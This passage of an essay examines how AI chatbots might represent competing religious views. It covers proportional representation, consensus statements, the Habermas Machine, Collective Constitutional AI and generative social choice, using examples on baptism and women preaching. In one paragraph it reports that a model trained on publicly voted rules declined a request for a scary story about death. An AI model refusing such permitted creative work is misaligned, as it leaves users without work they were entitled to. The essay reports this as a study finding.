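Distributional pluralism represents small groups in proportion to their numbers, which may mean they get almost no attention. If 2% of a population holds a view, 98% of users who ask one question each will not see it. Common measures of success barely change when a model leaves out a small group's view entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The match looks good because only a tenth of the probability is in the wrong place, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chooses.

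Equal weights don't solve this, because they depend on how the developer draws the groups. In the baptism mixture, equal weights for a Catholic and a Baptist model gave "real" a probability of 52%. If the developer splits the Catholic model into a Western and an Eastern one that answer identically, and again weights every model equally, the probability rises to 67%, even though nobody's beliefs have changed. A community could therefore increase its influence just by registering more branches.

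The best reply is that most users who ask for advice don't need a mixture. Population weights suit a developer who wants to estimate what people think. The granddaughter wants to understand two people, so it doesn't matter to her that Catholics far outnumber Baptists. Her question determines which views belong in the answer, and each should get as much space as it takes to explain. The Baptist view may deserve more space than the Catholic one if she grew up among Catholics.

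How common a practice is can still matter within each view. If nearly all Baptist churches would ask the boyfriend to be baptised before joining, the model should say so, and then mention the few that wouldn't. That is more useful than giving both practices equal space, and more honest than leaving the minority out.

### What if a tradition rejects the comparison itself?

The hardest objection to answer is that theological triage itself favors one tradition. It places baptism among the secondary doctrines, and Chao admits that this is a Protestant way of sorting. For Catholics and Orthodox Christians, the sacraments are part of what makes the Church the Church. Catholics also recite "one baptism for the forgiveness of sins" in the Nicene Creed, so they could reasonably call it a primary doctrine. A model that tells the boyfriend that baptism is a "secondary issue" has already given him the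 grandmother's view of how much it matters.

FMG-BENCH tries to correct for this. In specifically Catholic or Orthodox scenarios, the marking guide penalises answers that present defined dogma as private opinion. Chao also points to a similar ranking in Catholicism, which the Second Vatican Council called a "hierarchy of truths". But Catholics wouldn't necessarily put baptism on the same level as Protestants do. And in a scenario that compares two churches, a single marking guide has to serve both.

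Displaying many views also reflects particular values. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes that argument between perspectives is productive and plurality is worth pursuing. A strict believer may think it harmful to show errors attractively next to the truth, and no layout will satisfy him. A shared system can let his community run its own assistant, but it can't give everyone a comparison that he would approve of.

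For less strict communities, a developer can reduce the problem by letting each side explain what the disagreement is about. The two sides are partly answering different questions about baptism. The boyfriend's church asks whether God acted through the water and the words, while the grandmother's asks whether the boyfriend has professed his own faith and been baptised as a result. The model can give the granddaughter both questions before any answers, and leave out the word "secondary". Someone still has to edit the page, but neither church has to accept the other's account of what baptism is for.

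## Should a shared model say only what the parties agree on?

A chatbot that sets the Catholic and Baptist views of baptism side by side still shows each church a doctrine it rejects. Under the consensus-based approach, the chatbot would leave those doctrines out. It would say only what both churches teach, such as that Christ commanded baptism, that baptism uses water, and that churches baptise in the name of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. But that answer wouldn't tell the granddaughter why her grandmother thinks the boyfriend has never been baptised.

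That answer relies on beliefs the parties already share, which is only one meaning of consensus. Consensus can also mean that people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a Catholic and a Baptist might both want the chatbot to describe the two churches accurately, the Catholic out of respect for the Church's teaching and the Baptist because he thinks faith has to be free. Consensus can also mean a new statement that someone drafts to win as much support as possible.

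### Finding a shared core

A developer who wants a model to express only shared beliefs must first find out what those beliefs are. *IslamTrust*, a 2025 test of 406 multiple-choice questions in Arabic and English, measures how well models follow ethical principles on which the Sunni schools agree. The best of the Arabic-focused models in the original comparison chose the expected answer 66.5% of the time. *IslamTrust* concludes in its abstract that language models struggle with Islamic values.

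Larger general models do not. When Abbas and colleagues ran the test, GPT-4.1 scored 94.7%, GPT-5 95.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 95.6%, while ALLaM-7B, a small Arabic model, scored 57.4%. (Abdelaal and colleagues credit the 66.5% to GPT-4, apparently by mistake.)

A score of 95% shows that a model agrees with the answer key, so it matters where the key came from. The abstract refers to scholarly consensus and to "guidelines that ensure objectivity". *Dataset Card for IslamTrust* (Lahmar, Arafat and colleagues, 2025) lists the main sources as IslamQA.info, IslamQA.org and Islamic websites in general. One scholar, Muhammad Saalih al-Munajjid, supervises all the answers on IslamQA.info. He is a Salafi, part of a movement that puts the example of the earliest Muslims above loyalty to any school. IslamQA.org sorts its answers by school, so it records where the schools differ as well as where they agree.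 All four schools surely share many of the answers on both sites, but an answer's presence there doesn't show that they all accept it.

A more convincing method would be to give each question, without the answer, to several scholars from each school, and keep it only if they all choose the same option. The number of rejected questions would be worth publishing too, so that readers could see how small the shared core is.

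To limit a shared model to what the parties agree on, the developer would need to define consensus. Islamic law treats consensus (*ijma*) as a source of law, but jurists disagree about whose agreement counts. Most Sunni jurists count the agreement of the qualified scholars of a whole generation. Zahiri jurists accept only the agreement of Muhammad's companions, and Malikis give special weight to the practice of the early Muslims of Medina.

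Keeping to agreed questions also leaves a gap in testing. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) describes a test that uses only questions with one answer grounded in a text, and leaves disputed cases to later work. This is a sensible way to catch invented answers, but it can't detect when a system reduces jurists' disagreements to a single answer. In *Advances in AI Systems on Islamic Knowledge Capabilities*, a survey of 160 papers, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues warn that AI systems do this.

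### Acts that everyone accepts

People who disagree about the rules can sometimes approve of the same act. The couple who asked about guardians and witnesses can marry with the consent of the bride's guardian and in front of two witnesses, and then announce the marriage publicly. All four Sunni schools will then recognise the marriage on these points. Jurists recommend this kind of caution, which they call *khuruj min al-khilaf*, or stepping outside the disagreement. A chatbot could suggest it without knowing which school the couple follow, and the suggestion would be far more useful to them than a general statement such as "marriage is a serious commitment".

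The drawback is that an act valid for everyone has to meet every school's conditions, so the strictest rule applies on each point. Suppose a Hanafi woman's father refuses to consent to her marriage. Her own school may let her marry anyway, but an answer meant to satisfy every school would require his consent. Such a consensus can therefore be hard on the people whom a community's rules already restrict most.

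In other disputes, no act satisfies both sides. Parents must either baptise a baby or wait, and baptising the child again later would break a Catholic rule.

### The same rule for different reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy can stay united when its citizens will always hold conflicting religions and philosophies. He argued that they need to share only a conception of justice for their main political and economic institutions, which each group can support from within its own beliefs. He called this an **overlapping consensus**.

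Rawls's model case has three parties. One holds a religious doctrine whose account of faith leads to toleration. Another holds a liberal moral philosophy, such as Kant's or Mill's, that covers all of life. The third has no complete system, but thinks political values are sufficient by themselves and normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three support the same basic liberties. Rawls compares the shared principles to theorems that people can reach from different premises.

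He distinguishes this from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it suits them. The test is whether a group would still support the arrangement if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the 16th century would have failed this test. Both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended once one side became dominant.

The same test works for a shared chatbot. Suppose Catholics and Baptists agree that it should attribute each doctrine to the church that teaches it and not choose between them. Years later, 95% of its users are Catholic. If the Catholics now want it to give everyone Catholic answers, the agreement was only a truce. Rawls thought a truce could become a sincere agreement, because few people have worked out exactly how their religion bears on politics. They may accept toleration to avoid a war, come to value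 it, and later adjust their doctrine to fit. The Catholic Church's endorsement of religious liberty in the 1960s looks something like this.

Rawls's consensus, though, is about political institutions, and he expected churches to go on teaching their full doctrines. It would therefore be a mistake to cite him in favor of a chatbot that teaches only what all churches share. He also answered the objection that leaving religious truth out of politics treats it as unimportant, writing that the aim is neither to assert nor to deny any religious view. A parliament can do this because it never has to vote on whether infant baptism is valid, but it's harder for a chatbot when a user has just asked that question. His argument supports an agreed rule for how a public model handles the question, but it doesn't supply an answer.

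In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argues that judges have to decide cases quickly, alongside colleagues who disagree with them about liberty and equality. So they agree on who wins and on a narrow reason, without settling the deeper theory. Sunstein calls this an **incompletely theorised agreement**. People can agree to protect an endangered species, for example, even if some believe they have duties to nature, others think the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and others think it might one day yield a medicine.

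Sunstein contrasts this with Rawls's interest in people who agree on abstractions but disagree about particular cases. Such agreements are also common, as when people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he calls them crucial to making constitutions. But the people who apply such an agreement must decide much of what it means in particular cases, and they may never have been party to it.

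Developers should take this as a warning. A panel of clergy might agree that a model should "respect human life". The model would then have to apply that principle when a Jehovah's Witness asks about refusing a blood transfusion, and the panel members might be appalled by each other's answers. Showing them actual replies would be safer. If a priest and a Baptist pastor both approve a reply to the granddaughter, they don't have to agree on why it is good.

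Agreement on particulars has its own weaknesses. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer on why the commission that wrote America's sentencing guidelines relied on past practice. Its members couldn't work out what each crime deserved, because there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions". Past practice is easy to agree on because it already exists, but in a church it usually reflects the views of whoever has been in charge. A panel can also approve only a few hundred replies. The model has to generalise from those to everything else, and it may follow a principle that nobody on the panel would have accepted.

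### The Habermas Machine

If the parties have no suitable statement in common, a model can try to write one. The best-known attempt is the **Habermas Machine**, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested on 5,734 British adults. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system works like a mediator who talks to each party in private and then proposes a text:

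1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Nobody sees the others' opinions.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election in which every person has equal weight. The election method stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
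5. The process yields a few statements, which the people themselves rank. They then privately criticise the winner.
6. The system writes new statements using the opinions, the first winner and the criticisms. The people rank these too, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes. People preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time, and another experiment showed that this wasn't just because they saw it later. When the system revised its statement without the criticisms, people liked the result less.

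To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, offering a large bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's in 56% of comparisons, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

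Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's summary still lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other. A group that splits 4–1 scores 60 points, and a unanimous one scores 100. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average effect equals one person switching in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't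 converge. Mediation seems to matter more than the machine, because views also converged in rounds that the human mediators won.

The results for minorities are mixed. The researchers analysed the wording of each statement to estimate how much weight it gave the minority's opinions. The first statements gave them 29%, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and the revised ones gave them 36%. But the majority gained members more often than the minority did, in 29–32% of rounds compared with 20–26%. Dissenters could therefore influence the statement and still lose supporters.

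None of this seems likely to carry over to doctrine. The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, including prison numbers and asylum, but did not move on Brexit. Opinions on baptism are probably more like those on Brexit. Many churches would also be alarmed if their members changed their minds about a sacrament after 15 minutes with a mediator.

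### Criticism and successors

The Habermas Machine uses Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and a current model might well write better statements. The more serious criticisms concern the system's aim, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus, and that steering it that way may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández points out that the choices of target, training data and method of combining opinions each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

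Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that people may endorse a statement because it describes a "settled disagreement" fairly, even if it doesn't match their own view. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which gives people an agenda for their next discussion. It also notes that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

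Another limitation, which matters more for religion than for politics, is that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform its participants and assumes they already know the subject (*Democratic AI is Possible*, 2024). Five lay Catholics and Baptists might endorse "baptism welcomes a child into the community, and families can choose when to do it". The system would count this as a success, even though neither church teaches it.

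Deliberation still requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this with AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would make it easier to consult a whole denomination, but a representative that has little information about its user except "Baptist" may argue for stereotypical Baptist views instead of the user's own. *Habermolt* also describes alternatives to a single statement. Polis is an online platform where people vote on short comments and see which opinion groups emerge. Fish and colleagues (2025) developed a method for choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. Both keep the disagreement visible, so they are closer to the pluralist approach.

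### How the scoring rule chooses the statement

A system that drafts statements needs a rule for choosing among them, and reasonable rules can choose differently. Suppose 70% of the Christians in a town belong to churches that baptise babies and 30% to churches that don't. They share a school, and its chatbot needs one statement on baptism. The approval figures are invented:

- Statement A: "Parents should have their babies baptised, but churches should welcome families who wait."
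- Statement B: "Parents should raise their children in the faith and follow their own church on when to baptise."
- Statement C: "Baptism is important to Christians."

| Statement | Approval in larger group | Approval in smaller group | Overall approval | Groups' approval multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |

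A has higher overall approval than B because the larger group's enthusiasm outweighs the smaller group's dislike (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69). B scores higher when the groups' approval figures are multiplied, because a low figure for either group lowers the whole score. A developer can succeed under the first rule by pleasing the majority, while the second requires a statement to do reasonably well with both groups.

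The Habermas Machine's election counts people rather than groups. If only A and B were on the ballot, the one that more people ranked higher would win. Suppose the larger group made up 70% of voters and three-quarters of it preferred A. Those people would be 52.5% of all voters, so A would win even if everyone in the smaller group preferred B. In the experiments, minorities gained extra weight after they had criticised the first statement, so a developer who skips that step to save time may lose much of this protection.

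Multiplying the groups' approval rates gives small factions a lot of power. Suppose the town also has a third group, which makes up 2% of the population, and 50% of its members approve of A while 10% approve of B. A's score is now 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, and B's is 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036. The third group has moved A ahead of B, even though B still has the support of 59% of the town. If nobody in that group approved of a statement, its score would be zero however much everyone else liked it.

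One remedy is to raise each group's approval to the power of its share of the population before multiplying. In the original town, A scores 0.9⁰·⁷ × 0.2⁰·³, or about 0.57, and B scores 0.60. With the third group included, B still leads, by 0.58 to 0.57. This stops the small faction from reversing the result here, but an option still scores zero if nobody in one group approves of it. A developer could avoid that by setting a minimum, such as 50% approval in each group above a certain size, but would have to justify the size cutoff.

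Statement C wins under all of these rules but is useless. Approval doesn't measure whether a statement answers the question, so a system that maximises approval will drift towards platitudes. The developer should also ask people whether each statement told them what they needed to know, and reject the ones that didn't before comparing the rest.

### When is shared content enough?

The argument for keeping to shared content is strongest when the model speaks for all the parties at once. A school or hospital that serves several churches can't give its chatbot one church's doctrine without implying that the others belong less. If the chatbot says only what they all accept, nobody has to hear a rival's teaching from the institution, and no church has a reason to fight for control of the chatbot. Rawls similarly argues that taking the most divisive questions off the political agenda protects cooperation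 on the rest. When the model doesn't know the user's tradition, a shared answer also does less damage than a ruling from the wrong one.

But shared answers often don't cover the questions people need help with. The man deciding whether to walk to the mosque already knew that praying together was good. The parties also agree on less as more of them are included. Catholics and Baptists agree that Christ commanded baptism, that it is done with water, and that it is done in the name of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Oneness Pentecostals would reject the third point, because they baptise in the name of Jesus alone, and Quakers would reject the second. All four would then agree that Christ commanded baptism, but not on what baptism is.

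An answer limited to what the parties agree on can also mislead by what it omits. If a church's chatbot says only that "all members have gifts to offer", a woman who wants to preach can't tell whether her church has settled the question, is still arguing about it, or has never discussed it. Dissenters gain little from leaving out both views, because people still hear the majority's view from the pulpit, while the minority's view may have no other outlet.

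Churches negotiating with each other have made better use of consensus by recording their differences alongside it. In 1999, after decades of talks, the Catholic Church and the Lutheran World Federation signed a joint declaration on justification, the doctrine of how God puts sinners right with himself, which had been a central dispute of the Reformation. On each disputed point, the declaration sets out what both sides confess together, then explains in separate paragraphs how Lutherans and Catholics understand it. Both signed the whole text, including the paragraphs about the other's position.

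A chatbot could answer the granddaughter in the same form. It would begin with what the two churches share, say that they disagree about whether a baby can receive baptism, and then give each church's explanation in words that the church accepts. The churches would need to agree only on how to describe their disagreement. Each could veto a false account of its own teaching but couldn't remove the other's explanation. Quakers, who don't baptize with water, could add their own explanation without removing water baptism from the others.

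## Can a fair procedure decide what the model says?

Two churches can each approve an account of their own teaching, but the members of a single church may disagree about what it teaches. Suppose a church of 100 members has its own chatbot. Sixty members think that only men may preach or serve as pastors, 25 think that women may do both, and 15 think that women may preach but not serve as pastors. A woman in the church who feels called to preach asks the chatbot whether she may. Under the procedural approach, the members need to agree only on a fair way to choose the answer, not on the answer itself.

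### The argument for a fair process

The best-known version of the argument comes from a philosopher at Google DeepMind. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, denies that the main task is to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found it couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

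1. Reasonable people disagree about values and will go on disagreeing.
2. A model that follows one side's values imposes them on everyone else it affects.
3. Nobody should impose values on people without a justification that those people could accept.
4. People who disagree about values can still accept the same process as fair.
5. A model should therefore follow the principles that such a process produces.

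Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, use the third step to criticize two popular goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both goals leave too much undecided and that neither justifies a system's conduct to the people it affects. In the divided church, "be helpful" doesn't settle whether the chatbot should give the woman the majority's rule, the case against it, or both.

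The second step is weaker for a chatbot than for a government, because the woman can close the app. Gabriel accepts that less powerful forms of AI may not need the legitimacy that a democratic process confers. One church's assistant is probably one of these. The case for requiring such legitimacy is stronger for ChatGPT, which serves people of many traditions.

The fourth step is the weakest. Gabriel's approach assumes that people are free and equal. Most believers would agree that people have equal worth, but many deny that they have equal authority over doctrine. A Catholic may think it absurd to give a bishop and a lapsed teenager one vote each, while a Baptist may think it unfair to let the bishop decide. If they look for a fair way to choose between these procedures, they will have the same dispute again. The argument works best among people who already share a procedure, as the members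 of one church often do.

Gabriel suggests three ways to find fair principles. One is Rawls's overlapping consensus, for which he thinks human rights are a promising basis. Another is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. A church member who didn't know whether she would belong to the 60 or the 15, or whether she would feel called to preach, would probably reject a chatbot that hid the minority views. But believers behind the veil must also set aside what they think God has revealed, and some would say they should base their decision on that revelation.

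The third way is to combine people's views, for example by voting. Gabriel thinks a vote can make principles binding because people have actually endorsed them. But according to the research group MINT, its members Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in a 2025 article that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fall short on morally controversial questions. They argue that none of these methods gives enough reason to believe the model's answers or makes those answers politically legitimate.

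### From votes to a trained model

Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project have turned public votes into a working model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, and who had already read about or discussed generative AI.
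2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement.
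4. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, merged similar ones and rewrote them as 75 rules, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."
5. They trained a model on the rules by a method called constitutional AI. A model compares two draft answers and picks the one that fits a rule better, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely.

Each statement's score was the product of the two groups' approval rates, the same rule that favored the statement both groups could accept in the baptism example. A statement could reach the cut-off of 0.723 with about 85% agreement in each group, or with 100% in one and about 72% in the other.

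For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own rules. The two models did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and raters found them about equally helpful. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of one test. Raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's rules on harmlessness. Its 22-point lead, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, was just statistically significant, though Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent in their abstract.

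These results don't show that the model obeys the rules people voted for. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific rule. There are some signs that the rules had an effect. One rule prefers the response that is "least scary", and when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined while the other model wrote one. Few voters would have had that request in mind when they voted. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, which would make such surprises less likely.

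The larger problem for a divided church is that this scoring rule removes disputed statements. Suppose the software puts the 60 opponents of women's preaching in one group and the remaining 40 members in a second. "Only men may preach" then scores 1 × 0, and "women may preach" scores 0 × 1. Neither becomes a rule, so the woman's answer depends on whatever the model said before the vote. The same thing happened in the study. The researchers started the voting with 21 statements of their own, including that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither of these won enough agreement across the groups to become a rule. The method is better suited to questions of conduct, such as whether the chatbot should admit uncertainty or encourage people to talk to a pastor.

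*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern the rest. Multiplying the two groups' agreement answers part of this objection, since a bare majority isn't enough to adopt a statement. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. The 15 members who would let women preach but not lead had no group of their own in the example, and their objections would have little effect within a group of 40.

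The researchers also made decisions that voters might have disputed. They chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They left the model to resolve conflicts between rules, and they describe no vote on the finished list. A church could easily hold such a vote. It may be harder for the public to write the kind of constitution that Anthropic now uses. Nolan (2026) reports that the company has moved away from a simple list of principles towards explaining why Claude should act in certain ways, and people can't vote on a long explanation one sentence at a time.

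### Choosing several statements in proportion

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps the disputed views. A language model writes a fixed number of statements that together represent a population. It predicts how highly each person would rate any statement and drafts new statements that a given number of people would rate highly.

With 100 members and four statements, each statement should represent 25 people. The software looks for a statement and a group of 25 people whose lowest rating of that statement is as high as possible. It adds the statement to the list, sets those 25 people aside, and repeats the process with everyone left.

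If the model's predictions and drafts are perfect, the result satisfies a condition called **balanced justified representation**. Write *n* for the number of people, *k* for the number of statements, and *u*ᵢ(*s*) for person *i*'s rating of statement *s*. It must be possible to assign the people to the statements in equal numbers so that no group *G* meets all three of these conditions:

- *G* has at least *n*/*k* members.
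- Some possible statement *s* has *u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ θ for everyone in *G*, where θ is any chosen level of approval.
- Everyone in *G* rates his or her assigned statement below θ.

In other words, the list can't ignore a group that is large enough to deserve a statement and united enough to agree on one. Suppose the members of each group in the church fully endorse their own view and reject the other two:

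| Views in the four statements | Condition met? | Views left out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's, four times | No | Those of the 25 and the 15 |
| Majority's three times, the 25's once | Yes | That of the 15 |
| Majority's twice, the 25's once, the 15's once | Yes | None |

The guarantee covers the group of 25 but allows the list to omit the 15, though the software wouldn't necessarily omit them. After three rounds, it would have represented 50 members of the majority and all of the 25, leaving ten members of the majority and the 15. The last statement has to suit everyone left, so it would probably be a compromise that fully expresses neither view.

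The second group's protection is also fragile. If one of its members leaves the church, a statement requires 99/4 = 24.75 people, and the group has only 24. Even a protected group is less secure than it may seem, because the condition requires only one of its members to get a good enough statement. If the 25 agree only loosely, that statement might disappoint the rest.

The church could protect the 15 by asking for seven statements, since 100/7 is about 14.3. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) offer a better solution in *Generative Social Choice*, a successor to the first paper. They limit the total length of the statements and let the number and length of statements vary. With a limit of 200 words, the three groups control 120, 50 and 30 words. Thirty words are enough for "Women may preach, because Scripture describes women prophesying. Only men may be pastors, because Paul reserves authority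 over the congregation to them."

Boehmer and colleagues also calculate how much the model's mistakes weaken the guarantee. Suppose its drafts win only 80% of the supporters that the best statement would win, and it effectively considers only statements up to 75% of the permitted length. A group then has to be 1/(0.8 × 0.75), or about 1.67, times as large to have the same guarantee, so it would need 25 members to be sure of the 30 words that 15 members should control. This is the worst case, and the method did much better in simulations.

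The experiments with real opinions are encouraging, although the elaborate procedure may not add much. Fish and colleagues collected 100 Americans' views on abortion and produced five statements. They asked another 100 people to rate the statements, then assigned 20 of them to each statement in the way that gave the best ratings. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But when the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked it for five statements, the figure was 78.

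Boehmer and colleagues' version beat four simpler methods on three sets of drug reviews and a discussion of how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o wrote and judged the statements, so people still need to check the result. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that the guarantees depend on models being able to predict people's preferences. On abortion, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. As a safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend letting participants vote on the final list alongside their own statements and rejecting the list if it fails the condition.

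Boehmer and colleagues describe a population split nine to one and call a list that gives both opinions equal space highly misleading. The criticism is fair for a list meant to show what people think. But the woman who wants to preach, like the granddaughter who asked about baptism, needs to understand the arguments, so there is no reason for her church's chatbot to divide space by how many people hold each view.

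Another recent proposal, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), builds a single statement one word or part of a word at a time, and treats each choice as a decision that should be fair to all participants. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), people say how much they like each option and which options they find acceptable. The aim is to exclude only indefensible options, and individuals and minorities keep the power to withhold consent. If the majority's statement misrepresents the 15, that power might be worth more to them than a statement of their own.

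### Who gets a vote?

Every procedure needs a list of participants, and the list can decide the outcome. Suppose the church also consults 40 former members, many of whom left over this question. Thirty share the view of the 25, and ten share the view of the 15. The largest group then falls from 60% of the voters to 43% and loses its majority. If only the pastors vote, and the church has always required them to be men who accept its teaching, they will probably all vote against the woman.

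The political philosopher Robert Goodin points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that a group can't vote on who its members are until it has decided who may take part in that vote. He favors including everyone whose interests a decision affects. But the people affected depend on what the group decides, and that depends on who votes. He argues that the only consistent version of this principle includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could be nearly everybody in the world. The problem is also unsolved in AI research. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a kind of voting rule and leaves open how to identify the people with a stake in it and how much weight each should have.

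Current members have a claim to be consulted because they live with what the chatbot tells their families, but some know little about the doctrine. Clergy and scholars know it well, but the majority's rules often determine who can become clergy or scholars. Lapsed members may best understand the burden a rule imposes, though it no longer binds them and some want the church to fail. People the majority excludes may have the most at stake. Leaving Ahmadis out of a poll of Muslims in Pakistan, for example, decides in advance the disputed question of whether Ahmadis are Muslims.

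Equal votes may also be unfair when people have unequal stakes. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that responds to Gabriel, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On that view, the claim of a woman who feels called to preach should count for more than that of a man with a mild opinion about women preaching. Her opponents would reply that nobody has a claim to change a command of God.

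A panel can make it easier to choose participants. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about city planning, suggests 12 to 18 members, most of them selected at random to reflect the population's diversity, with a few seats for people who have a particular stake. But a small panel can miss a minority. In a large church divided like this one, a random panel of 12 would have no member from the 15% group about 14% of the time. *The urban right to AI* also recommends recording disagreements and not claiming that any individual speaks for a group. That would help here, because two women on a church panel may disagree about preaching.

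The problem becomes easier if the church separates questions that different people should answer. Its governing body can say what the church officially teaches, while a survey is the right way to find out what members believe. If a woman tells the chatbot that her husband uses the ban on preaching to keep her from speaking at all, women who have been in her position should help write the reply, even if they have since left the church.

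### Can a vote settle doctrine?

Many believers will object that God's commands don't depend on a vote. If 11 of the 60 changed their minds next year, the majority view would become a minority view, but nobody in the church would think that the truth about preaching had changed.

A community can vote on what the chatbot says without voting on what is true. The church already has to decide what to print in its catechism, and religious traditions have long had procedures for such decisions, some of which involve voting. At the Second Vatican Council in 1965, the Catholic bishops approved the declaration on religious liberty by 2,308 votes to 70. The declaration also needed the pope's approval. Catholics see a council as a way to recognise the truth and state it with authority, so they don't believe that this vote made the teaching true.

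The Church of England's General Synod has separate houses for bishops, clergy and lay members, and major changes can require two-thirds of each. In 2012, 73% of all votes supported women bishops, but the proposal failed because the laity fell six votes short. It passed in 2014, with arrangements for parishes that couldn't accept a woman's ministry. The two-thirds rule had blocked a large majority, but it gave the minority enough power to bargain, which the group of 15 would lack under a simple majority vote.

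Rabbinic Judaism follows the majority of scholars in disputes about law. In a story in the Talmud, a voice from heaven supports Rabbi Eliezer, but his colleagues overrule it because the Torah "is not in heaven". The Mishnah, an earlier collection of rabbinic law, explains that it records rejected opinions because a later court may want to rely on them. A chatbot could follow both practices by giving the accepted ruling first and then the dissent. The story is also a warning, because Rabbi Eliezer's colleagues went on to ban him from their company.

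When Sunni jurists have no consensus, their schools' different rulings can coexist, and the jurists don't vote to choose among them. For congregational prayer, this procedure yields several rulings, so a developer who holds a vote to pick one would be replacing the tradition's own procedure with another.

These procedures only partly answer the objection. They give a developer a result that members already have reason to accept, but they have often excluded women and lay people. John Henry Newman, later a cardinal, argued in 1859 that ordinary believers had preserved the faith better than the bishops during a fourth-century doctrinal crisis, so even a very traditional church may have reasons to consult lay people. Councils and synods are also slow. A chatbot gets questions every day that they have not considered, and somebody has to decide what it says in the meantime. They also cannot settle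 disputes between traditions, because a Baptist has no reason to accept the vote of a Catholic council.

### Whom have AI companies consulted?

PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that AI executives acknowledge laboratories can't answer moral questions alone. So far, though, the executives have asked religious thinkers for advice but kept the decisions for themselves.

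In late March 2026, Anthropic met around 15 religious thinkers to help refine Claude's constitution. Gizmodo describes them as Christian leaders. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, one of them, Greg Cootsona, received an email. Anthropic found another, the Catholic ethicist Brian Patrick Green, through a friend of a friend after asking for names. No church chose either man as its representative. Green told Business Report (2026) that the meeting was the first of a planned series with religious and philosophical traditions.

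Scientific American also mentions a meeting in late April with Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. This may have been the "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, because the five bodies Gizmodo lists as participants come from the same traditions. None of the five is Muslim, although Islam was the most common subject of the religious requests OpenAI counted.

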